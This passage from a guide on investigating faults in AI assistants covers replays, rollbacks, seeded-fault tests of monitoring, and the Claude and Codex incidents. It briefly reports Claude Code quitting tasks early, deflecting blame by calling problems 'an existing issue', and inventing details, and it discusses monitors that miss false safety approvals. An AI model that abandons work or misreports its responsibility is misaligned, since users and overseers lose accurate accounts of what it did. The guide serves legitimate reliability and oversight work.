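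The company shouldn't use these tests to estimate its error rate, because they cover only mistakes that someone noticed and reported. They also need maintenance. If the company extends the return period for sale items to 21 days, a test that checks for "14 days" will reject correct answers, so the test should read the limit from the policy database each time it runs.

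## Tracing an alert or complaint to its cause

A test built from a complaint can confirm that a repair works, but first someone has to find out what needs repairing. When the customer with the sale jacket complained on November 27, the fault could have been in the model, the system prompt, the document search or the help page itself. An investigation normally has seven steps:

1. Confirm the failure on real examples.
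2. Find the slice of traffic that it affects.
3. Compare its start with the date of every change to the model, prompt, software and servers.
4. Replay logged requests.
5. Remove the suspected changes one at a time.
6. Roll back the change responsible.
7. Search old logs for other customers who got the same wrong answer.

If a failure is costing customers money, the team should immediately undo the change that most likely caused it and investigate afterward. Before undoing it, the team should save the logs, the search index and the current settings, because undoing a change can destroy the evidence.

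### Confirming the failure and finding the slice

In April 2026, a customer complained that the coding tool Claude Code was inventing details. One possible cause was a new default that lowered reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team read five conversations the customer had reported. Every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default. Claude had not reasoned in the turns where it made up details, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with a lot of reasoning were correct.

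This pointed to adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, and Cherny suggested turning it off. One person replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor answers. Anthropic had a good hypothesis from the five conversations but had not proven the cause.

The next step is to look for a property that the bad answers share. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case, in which ChatGPT began to mention goblins more and more often. Users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy" received only 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the goblins. Per response, goblins were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere:

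(66.7% ÷ 2.5%) ÷ (33.3% ÷ 97.5%) = 78

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor the outputs that mentioned them. But the habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins even more often. The slice helped OpenAI find the cause but didn't show how far the problem had spread.

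### Comparing the start with the list of changes

The first bad answer a team finds may not be the first one the assistant gave. Suppose the company cut the limit for sale items from 60 days to 14 on October 20 and started using a new model version on October 28. The company deletes the text of conversations after 30 days, so an engineer who searches it on November 27 will find wrong answers going back only to October 28. The engineer may blame the new model, even though the wrong answers could have started earlier.

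The metadata, which the company keeps for 13 months, shows the real cause. The hash of the outdated policy page appears in logs from long before the new model arrived, and it still appears after October 20. The assistant had been saying "60 days" all along, which became wrong when the policy changed. The list of changes should therefore include changes to policies, prices and laws as well as to software.

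Even a complete list of changes may leave many possible causes. If the company makes four changes a day and can only narrow the start of a failure to a three-day period, it has 12 changes to consider. It can rule out any change made after the failure began, unless there is more than one fault. A later change can also make an old fault much worse, so complaints may surge some time after the fault began.

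### Replaying a request

An engineer should replay a logged request twice, once with exactly what the model first received, including the saved help page and recorded order details, and once through the live product. In the jacket case, the model answers "60 days" with the saved page and "14 days" when the engineer swaps in the current page and changes nothing else, so the page is the cause.

For an agent, the saved replay should also use recorded tool results. Otherwise, replaying a refund request could pay the customer twice.

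#### Why the fault may not reappear

Random sampling is one reason. If a fault appears in a share p of replays, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To have at least a 95% chance of reproducing a fault, an engineer needs five replays if it appears half the time, 29 if it appears 10% of the time, and 299 if it appears 1% of the time. An engineer who closes the complaint after three replays will miss the 10% fault in 73% of cases.

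Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice between tokens, but some models don't support this. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two other sampling settings.

Even at a temperature of zero, answers to the same prompt can differ because of how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. For example, on a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

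*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that running the same prompt 1,000 times on standard software produced 80 different answers, according to a forum summary. After the calculations were rewritten so that batch size didn't affect them, every run gave the same answer, but the new version was slower. A company that runs its own model could use the slower version only for investigations. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system called LLM-42 that limits the slowdown by enforcing identical outputs only for requests that need them.

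*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences significantly affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had almost no effect on those with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The assistant would therefore probably copy "60" from the old page in every replay, but a number it had partly guessed could change between replays.

A replay can also fail because the conditions have changed. If someone refreshes the search index on November 26, the live product will answer "14 days" on November 27, and the complaint will look like a one-time mistake. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random seed can't keep a web page or a database from changing. They recommend saving the model's full input, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of available tools.

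The provider may also have changed the model without notice. OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint" field to help customers track such changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). If the fingerprint in the log differs from the one in the replay, the engineer isn't testing the same system.

### Removing changes and rolling back

If one change caused the failure and the team can reproduce it reliably, finding that change among 12 takes at most four tests. The team tests a version with only the first six changes to see which half contains the cause, then keeps halving. But each test needs many tasks if the failure is a small loss of quality. Distinguishing a version that completes 80% of tasks from one that completes 77% takes about 2,900 tasks for each version, though running the same tasks on both can reduce this number.

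Halving doesn't work when several small problems add up. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team linked customers' reports to the exact hardware that had handled their requests, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), and tested one hypothesis after another. The team retested old versions of the program and two months of prompt changes, and ruled out the prompts as a cause. It also found two extra line breaks in the requests to the model, but they were harmless.

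The investigation found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse the more often it had to summarize a long conversation to make room, and a growing share of sessions needed those summaries. That part of the decline came from a change in how people used Codex, so it would not have matched the date of any release.

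The team had still missed at least one fault. A security feature that shipped on October 1 was removing settings that some users' programs needed to find their fast math libraries. The feature ran before Codex started logging and gave no warning. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, an outside user, describes tracing the problem to one code change and reporting it on January 8, 2026. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault affected only certain setups, so it might have gone unnoticed even after OpenAI decided to move all its employees to the public version.

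A rollback also tests the suspected cause. If errors fall in the affected slice and stay the same elsewhere, the team has probably found the cause. If they fall everywhere, something else may have changed at the same time. In the jacket case, restoring the old model would have had no effect because the search index needed refreshing.

### Finding the other customers

At 20 a day, about 760 customers received the wrong limit between October 20 and November 27. The company still has the text of about 600 of those answers. To find the remaining customers, it can search the metadata for requests that used the outdated page and involved a sale item. That search will also return customers who asked about something else, such as return postage, so the company may have to write to some people who never read the wrong limit. That is better than waiting for customers who did read it to have their returns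 refused.

### Three server faults in August and September 2025

The first of the two Claude incidents began on August 5, 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Two more faults began in late August. The table gives the dates for each fault, but Anthropic didn't say which faults caused the early reports or exactly when it identified every cause.

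| Fault | Start | First reports | Cause found | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Early August | After an investigation that began in late August | September 4; complete on Anthropic's and Google's services by September 16 |
| Corrupted text | August 25 | Late August | By September 2 | September 2 |
| Likely words dropped | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Late August; later for Opus 3 | By September 4 for Haiku 3.5 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

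On August 29, a change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Complaints surged on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change, which looked routine. The fault had begun more than three weeks earlier, so an engineer who made the connection might still have mistaken August 29 for its start.

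About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users because each person sends many messages. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently of one another, someone who sends 50 messages has a 33% chance of at least one going to the wrong place. These requests weren't independent, because the system tended to keep a conversation on the same server. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, which helps explain why the reports seemed contradictory.

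The corrupted text came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, which caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters and could also cause obvious errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

The third fault dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround because its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. This happened because different parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025, Anthropic fixed this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

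This fault was unusually hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic had tested its changes before release and tried them on small groups of servers. Its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made it harder to confirm the failures on real examples. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and plans to run them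 continuously on the live service. It also plans to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

In the second incident, the faults were in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the model servers were working properly, which narrowed the search, but finding all three causes still took weeks.

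| Change | Start | First reports | Cause found | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | Soon afterward | Through customer feedback, by April 7 | April 7 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 | No date given | After more than a week, by April 10 | April 10 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | No date given | By April 20 | April 20 |

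Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort to medium because, in high mode, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Customers soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had underestimated how much they would mind the loss of quality. It tried to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, so it reversed the change.

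The second change contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and customers noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool use. The bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input, which probably explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

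Replaying a single request wouldn't have revealed this bug, because it appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and internal use. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic had it review the code with all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

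The third cause was the 100-word limit on final answers, which came with a 25-word limit on text between tool calls. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each one. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the 3% drop on one of its broader evaluations. According to Anthropic, the instruction hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line alone with a different prompt might have missed the effect.

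Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also use more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality, and have more of its staff use the public version.

### One customer's 6,852 session files

While Anthropic was investigating, a customer published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, 2026. The customer had Claude write it from the logs of four software projects. InfoQ attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Laurenzo wrote a widely reported complaint on GitHub.

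The most useful measurements come from what Claude did:

| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | February 13 – March 7 | March 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

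All four measures got worse. Interruptions rose further to 11.4 between March 24 and April 1, the period in which the bug that deleted reasoning began. A company could compute measures like these without reading much text, and a lasting fall in files read per edit would have been a good reason to look at real sessions.

But the baseline is short and unstable. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3 the week after, both within the "good" period. The customer also ran more sessions at a time, up from one to three in February to between five and more than ten in early March, and worked across more projects. Claude had also deleted most of the January logs.

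Another measure came from a script that stopped Claude from quitting early or avoiding responsibility, for example by calling a problem "an existing issue." The script fired 173 times in 17 days after March 8 and never before, a figure emphasized in the analysis. The zero count before then is weak evidence because the customer built the script in response to those incidents, adding phrases as Claude used them. Running the finished script over all the old transcripts would have been a fairer comparison.

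The analysis linked the decline to a feature that hid Claude's reasoning, because complaints grew as Anthropic rolled it out in early March. Cherny, replying as bcherny, disputed this, saying that the feature changed only what users could see and that locally stored transcripts would lack the hidden reasoning even though the model had produced it. The customer's own data also count against the feature as the original cause, since files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 in mid-February, before any reasoning disappeared from the logs.

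The claim that Claude reasoned less has more support. The analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from the length of an attached code, which closely tracked the length of reasoning when it was visible (a correlation of 0.971 in 7,146 cases). By this estimate, typical reasoning was 67% shorter in late February than before February 9. Cherny didn't reject the figure and named two changes that would have contributed: adaptive thinking, which became the default on February 9, and the lower effort setting, which Cherny dates to March 3. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a drop in February.

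The three causes in Anthropic's later account all began in March or April and don't include adaptive thinking, so the February decline remains unexplained. Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause, but Opus 4.6 launched at the same time, and a new model may work differently.

Anthropic's account also supports the argument that reasoning matters for difficult coding. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting after complaints and found that deleting earlier reasoning made Claude forgetful. The analysis offers much weaker evidence for its suggestion that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Reasoning was shorter at some hours, but people may do different work at different times of day, and one of the hours with the longest reasoning had only 13 samples. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

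### Using models to find the faulty step

Agents can take hundreds of steps, so reading the trace of even one failed run can take a long time. Researchers have tried using a model to find the step where the run went wrong, but the results so far are poor.

The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed traces from multi-agent systems, each labeled with the earliest error that caused the failure (*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, 2026). The two usual scores are step accuracy, the share of traces in which the model identifies the exact step, and agent accuracy, the share in which it identifies the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

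*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites the original Who&When study's step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts.

Later methods do better. AgenTracer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 labeled failures and outperformed larger models on Who&When. *FALAT* (Rafi, 2026) follows the dependencies between steps to separate the original error from later steps that repeat it, then checks whether correcting a suspected step would have been enough to get the right result. This check resembles removing changes one at a time, and it is a sensible way to test any model's guess.

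#### How much of the score comes from position

Some high scores mean little, because the labeled step is often the last one. In Naagarajan and Streif's main data, agents served simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. They therefore subtract the accuracy of the best such rule:

gain = method's accuracy − accuracy of the best position rule

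If a tool finds the right step 70% of the time and the rule finds it 67% of the time, reading the trace has improved accuracy by only three percentage points.

Many failures have no decisive step, meaning the earliest action after which the correct result is no longer possible. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found such a step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had given up, as the support assistant would if it passed a customer to a person without issuing a refund it could have issued. The label for such a run marks the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

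For failures with a confirmed decisive step, always choosing the last step did little better than chance. For failures where the agent gave up, none of the methods tested beat that rule, although several published systems clearly beat it on other data. Labels can also be wrong or disputed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the decisive step is often ambiguous and that identifying it may require considerable expertise.

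#### What a trace leaves out

More complete logs make faults easier to locate. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark, TraceElephant, in which traces that included the agents' inputs improved fault location by up to 76.5% over traces with only their outputs. *TelemetrySuffBench* itself tests whether a trace contains enough information to distinguish a fault's origin from the moment it takes effect, its first visible sign and the final failure.

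In the jacket case, the fault began on October 20, when the search index kept the old policy page. It took effect on November 12, when the assistant retrieved that page, and the first visible sign was "60 days" in the answer. The trace for that request shows the retrieval and the answer but nothing about October 20, so a model that read only the trace could at best point to the retrieval step. To find that the index was out of date, it would also need the change log and the current policy, as a human investigator would.

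## Testing whether the detection controls work

The company's monitoring raised no alert about sale returns in the 38 days between the policy change and the customer's complaint. A dashboard looks the same whether nothing is wrong, the detectors can't pick up a fault, or the alerts have stopped working.

Suppose a serious fault is present in one week out of ten, and the controls catch 60% of such faults within the week. After a week with no alerts, the chance that a fault is present falls only from 10% to 4.3%:

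(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

If someone has muted the alerts, a quiet week is no evidence, and the chance stays at 10%. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter in a guide to running software services, advises teams to make sure muted alerts come back on when the event that justified muting them is over. The support company can find the simplest breakdowns by sending itself a test alert every morning and comparing the number of logged requests with the number its servers handled. It has to introduce faults on purpose to learn which ones its detectors miss.

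### Seeding faults

A seeded fault is a known failure that the team inserts to see whether the controls notice it. These would suit the support assistant:

| Seeded fault | How to insert it | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document in the search index | Change the returns policy but stop the index from refreshing | Comparison of page hashes, answers graded against the current policy |
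| Truncated prompt | Cut off the last third of the system prompt | Answer length, refusal rate, fixed test questions |
| Weaker model on 1% of traffic | Send 1% of questions to a cheaper model | Model name in the log, error rate for each model |
| Empty tool result | Make the order lookup succeed but return nothing | Share of empty results, repeated questions |
| Disabled filter | Let the safety filter pass everything | Known bad messages that the filter should block |
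| Logging outage | Stop one server's log for an hour | Logged requests compared with requests served |

A malfunctioning content filter was the main symptom in 3.8% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but it is easy to forget the filter when testing detection controls.

Most of these tests should run in a separate copy of the product, with its own search index, log and alerts. The team can feed the copy yesterday's redacted questions and recorded tool results, so that it can't pay refunds. The weaker model can safely run on live questions if the software sends its answers only to the monitoring system and gives customers the usual answers. Neither method tests customer feedback, so an employee can file a complaint as a customer would, and the team can time how long the complaint takes to reach an engineer.

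A seeded fault has to resemble a real one. If the team uploaded an old policy page to the index as a test, an alert for new uploads might catch it, but in the jacket case the index kept the old page without anyone uploading anything.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for programs that audit AI agents, set five conditions for a planted fault:

- It matches a documented kind of failure.
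- A program that looks only for traces of the planting can't easily find it.
- Runs with and without the fault otherwise look alike.
- The label doesn't depend on any detector.
- People have confirmed that the fault is real.

The researchers' own planted faults didn't meet all five conditions. In the first set, the edit broke a pattern that held in the original runs, and a program that checked only for that break found every fault. A second set removed that clue, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it met the first three conditions, and people had not yet confirmed the faults. They therefore didn't count the results from either set as evidence.

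*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts a fault, such as a delay in one agent's model call, at a chosen point and marks the affected step in the trace. The mark makes the test easy to score, but the team has to hide it from the detectors.

#### The weaker model

If the weaker model gives seriously wrong answers 6% of the time and handles 1% of traffic, it raises the overall error rate from 2.00% to 2.04%, a change too small to detect in any sample the team could practically grade. If the log records which model wrote each answer, the team can grade about 140 of the weaker model's 500 daily answers, which takes seven hours and has an 80% chance of detecting its higher error rate.

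If a provider made the same switch secretly, the company probably wouldn't notice. Even the best tests for model substitution are unreliable when only a small share of answers comes from another model. With 200 requests and a 5% share, *API-TAIL* detected the switch between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the models and settings. The researchers didn't test a 1% share, but 200 requests would then return two answers from the other model on average, and none 13% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that requests random numbers or strings from a model. The test detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average, for pairs of models that were different enough to test. The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share, so detecting a 1% share would take about 30 times as many. Ordinary benchmarks are even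 less useful, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that compressed models generally scored close to the originals.

### Measuring misses and delays

For each seeded fault, the team should record whether anyone noticed it, when, and through which signal. The miss rate is the share of seeded faults that nobody notices within a period fixed in advance, such as two weeks. Time to detect runs from the first affected answer to when someone on the team recognizes that something is wrong. The team should also record when each signal first appeared, because people can take a long time to recognize a problem after an early signal. For example, Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the August 2025 reports about Claude from normal variation in feedback, so weeks passed before it investigated.

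An average time to detect can look good because it leaves out missed faults. If a team notices three faults after one hour, three after five hours and never notices another four, the average for the six it noticed is three hours. The team should report the 40% miss rate next to that average.

The people on duty shouldn't know when a test will happen. The team also needs periods without seeded faults for comparison, because an alert that goes off on half of all ordinary days will coincide with about half of the one-day tests by chance.

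#### What 30 out of 30 proves

If the controls catch all 30 seeded faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 9.5%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the controls would have to catch all of 299 seeded faults. If they miss three of 30, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

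These limits apply only to faults like the ones the team seeded. Seeding 30 outdated pages tests one kind of failure 30 times and doesn't show whether the controls would catch truncated prompts. With ten faults of each of three kinds and no misses, the limit for any one kind is 26%. The team should draw faults from its own incidents and from those that other companies have published, but it can't seed failures that nobody has thought of.

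### What published tests have found

Few published studies deliberately insert faults to test the monitoring of AI products, and the ones described here used experimental agents rather than a product with customers. A larger group of studies, of which *ReliabilityBench* is typical, inserts faults to test whether agents keep working rather than whether anyone notices the faults (*ReliabilityBench*, 2026).

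The closest match to such a test is *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026). Zhang, Li and colleagues ran five agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that evaluates job candidates, and inserted ten types of fault, producing 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones. Five language models then read each trace, which carried no sign of the insertion, and ranked the likely faults. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

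Results depended heavily on the type of fault. When a tool returned an error, each model had the right fault among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. When a safety check wrongly approved a request, no model did so in more than one of 25. The models usually classified those traces as clean, because a false approval looks like a real one to a reader who doesn't know that the request broke the rules. Giving some of the models a normal run for comparison helped with oversized responses and some delays but not with false approvals.

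The test was harder than ordinary monitoring, because a team can act on an alert that doesn't name the fault. It also didn't evaluate any simple rules as detectors. The researchers checked that every seeded loop contained at least three identical tool calls, so a rule that counts identical calls would have found all 25, although it might also have flagged harmless repeats. The language models found between 2 and 12 of them. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, its first guess changed in 48% of cases, so a company that uses a model as a detector should repeat each test.

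*TelemetrySuffBench* reports much better detection. Using only fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions, five models distinguished faulty runs from clean ones with F1 scores of at least 99.5%. But every faulty run ended with a check that compared the result with the correct record and reported the mismatch. A support assistant that quotes the wrong return limit has no such check. Using the same fields, the models rarely identified the step where the fault began, succeeding at most 0.5% of the time.

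Detectors also need steps to observe after a fault occurs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) collected 2,823 live agent runs. With the same limit on false alarms, the detection rate was 38% in one group of runs, where a fault typically left four more steps, and 57% in another, where it left eight. The gap nearly closed, to 53% and 56%, when the researchers compared runs with equal numbers of steps left. This gives the support company another reason to put a strict check just before a refund, since a fault at the last step leaves almost nothing for a monitor to detect.

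### How much the signals overlap

Suppose three detectors catch 60%, 40% and 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, together they catch:

1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.95) = 77%

If the two weaker signals catch only faults that the first also catches, the total stays at 60%. The company can't tell from the three rates alone how much the signals overlap, so it has to record every signal that detected each fault, including those that came after the first alert.

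Suppose it seeds 100 faults and gets this result:

| Signal | Faults caught | Caught by no other signal |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | 60 | 27 |
| Graded sample | 40 | 8 |
| Customer complaints | 5 | 4 |

Alerts, grading and complaints together catch 72 of the 100 faults. Alerts and grading both catch 32 of the same faults, compared with the 24 expected if they were independent, so they tend to miss the same ones. Complaints catch only five faults, compared with 40 for grading, but four of those five are missed by the other two methods. That is half as many new faults as grading adds to alerts. A manager who dropped the complaints channel because of its 5% detection rate would lose those four faults.

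Adding more detectors of the same kind may help very little. In the experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, all five models together could have caught at most three of the 25 false approvals, even if each caught different ones. In the jacket case, a confidence score and a source check would both have failed because they relied on the same outdated page.

Real incidents can also show overlap, but a list of known incidents leaves out every fault that nobody noticed. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many were missed. If alerts found 30 faults in a year, complaints found 20, and 12 were found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. The company knows of 38, so about 12 went unnoticed. The estimate assumes that alerts and complaints find faults independently. If both tend to find the obvious faults, the true number is higher.

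### Releasing changes gradually

Even a good detector takes time to catch a failure. Trying a new version on 5% of customers first limits how many people a bad change can reach in that time, and it also helps with baselines. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the traffic that gets the new version the canary and the rest the control. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of requests gets 5% of the traffic. The overall failure rate is only 1%, which is barely visible on a chart of all traffic but obvious when the chart separates the versions.

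Wrong answers take more work to find than failed requests. Suppose a new system prompt raises the assistant's serious error rate from 2% to 4%. A canary release to a random 5% of customers would cause 50 extra errors a day, compared with 1,000 if every customer got the new prompt. People must grade about 1,140 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, which takes 114 hours in total. The canary produces that many answers in about half a day.

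*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a changed prompt 5% to 10% of traffic and watching response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. Those signals would not expose the doubled errors here. At the feedback rates assumed earlier, the canary would get about nine thumbs-downs a day instead of eight, and response times and server error rates would look normal. The company also has to grade answers during the test.

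Google warns against replacing the whole system and comparing the weeks before and after, because something else may have changed at the same time. It also advises running one canary at a time and using no more than about a dozen metrics. The canary should last long enough to include the conditions that cause trouble. A canary of short sessions would have missed Claude Code's idle-session bug. Anthropic has since promised "soak periods", in which a risky change stays under observation before wider release.

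A comparison group can't reveal a fault that affects both groups. If the old and new versions of the assistant search the same outdated index, both answer "60 days" and the comparison shows no difference. Drift adds another difficulty, because the unusual questions that prompted a new version may also have made it flawed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of releasing models gradually under such conditions.

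### Owners, responses and reviews

Detection is of little use if each person assumes that someone else is dealing with the alert. Besides its named owner, every alert needs a substitute for when the owner is away and a written response that goes beyond the first step. For a mismatch between the search index and the website, the response might be:

1. Open both versions of the page and confirm that they differ.
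2. Save a copy of the index, then refresh it.
3. Ask the assistant the affected question five times.
4. Search the log for the old page's hash and send the list of customers to the support manager.

The response plan should also name who may switch off refunds or roll back a release without asking anyone. A seeded fault tests all this at once, because the team can see whether the owner reacted and whether the instructions worked.

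Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers resolved generative-AI incidents faster when a troubleshooting guide existed. This is some evidence that guides help, but they may be more common for familiar problems, which are easier to fix anyway. Alerts from monitors reached the right team on the first attempt 90.7% of the time, partly because they identified the failing service.

Thresholds need a review after every change of model, because the same cutoff can flag far more or fewer answers if the new model's confidence scores have a different range. Changing the judge model matters as much, because an upgrade can introduce new mistakes even when it improves overall accuracy. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that grade search results. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the newer model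 misjudged 4.8% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly with one prompt, and 11.5% with another.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the documents changes. The company can rerun its seeded faults at the same time and record why it accepted or reversed each change.

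### An auditor's checklist

One participant in the NIST workshops asked about commercial monitoring tools, "Has anyone assessed them?", according to Rao and colleagues. An auditor should ask the same about the company's own controls and request evidence of how they performed:

| Evidence to request | What to check |
|---|---|
| Results of all seeded-fault tests | Do they include misses, several kinds of fault and periods without faults? |
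| Incident list with dates and first signals | How often did customers notice before the company did? |
| Log counts and server counts for the same day | Do they match, and does the log cover every server? |
| Record for a complaint the auditor picks | Can staff find the answer, the model version and the documents used? |
| Alert list with owners and written responses | Do the owners know about the alerts, and what did they do last time? |
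| List of muted alerts | Who muted each one, and when will it come back on? |
| Overlap table | Which faults did every signal miss, and what has the team changed since? |
| Release records | Was there a comparison group, and did anyone grade its answers? |
| Dates of model changes and threshold reviews | Did a review follow each change? |
| Human grades used to check the judge model | Do they cover the current judge, the current assistant and recent questions? |

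The auditor should also choose a fault that the team hasn't practiced, have an engineer insert it into the safe copy without telling the people on duty, and time how long they take to notice it.
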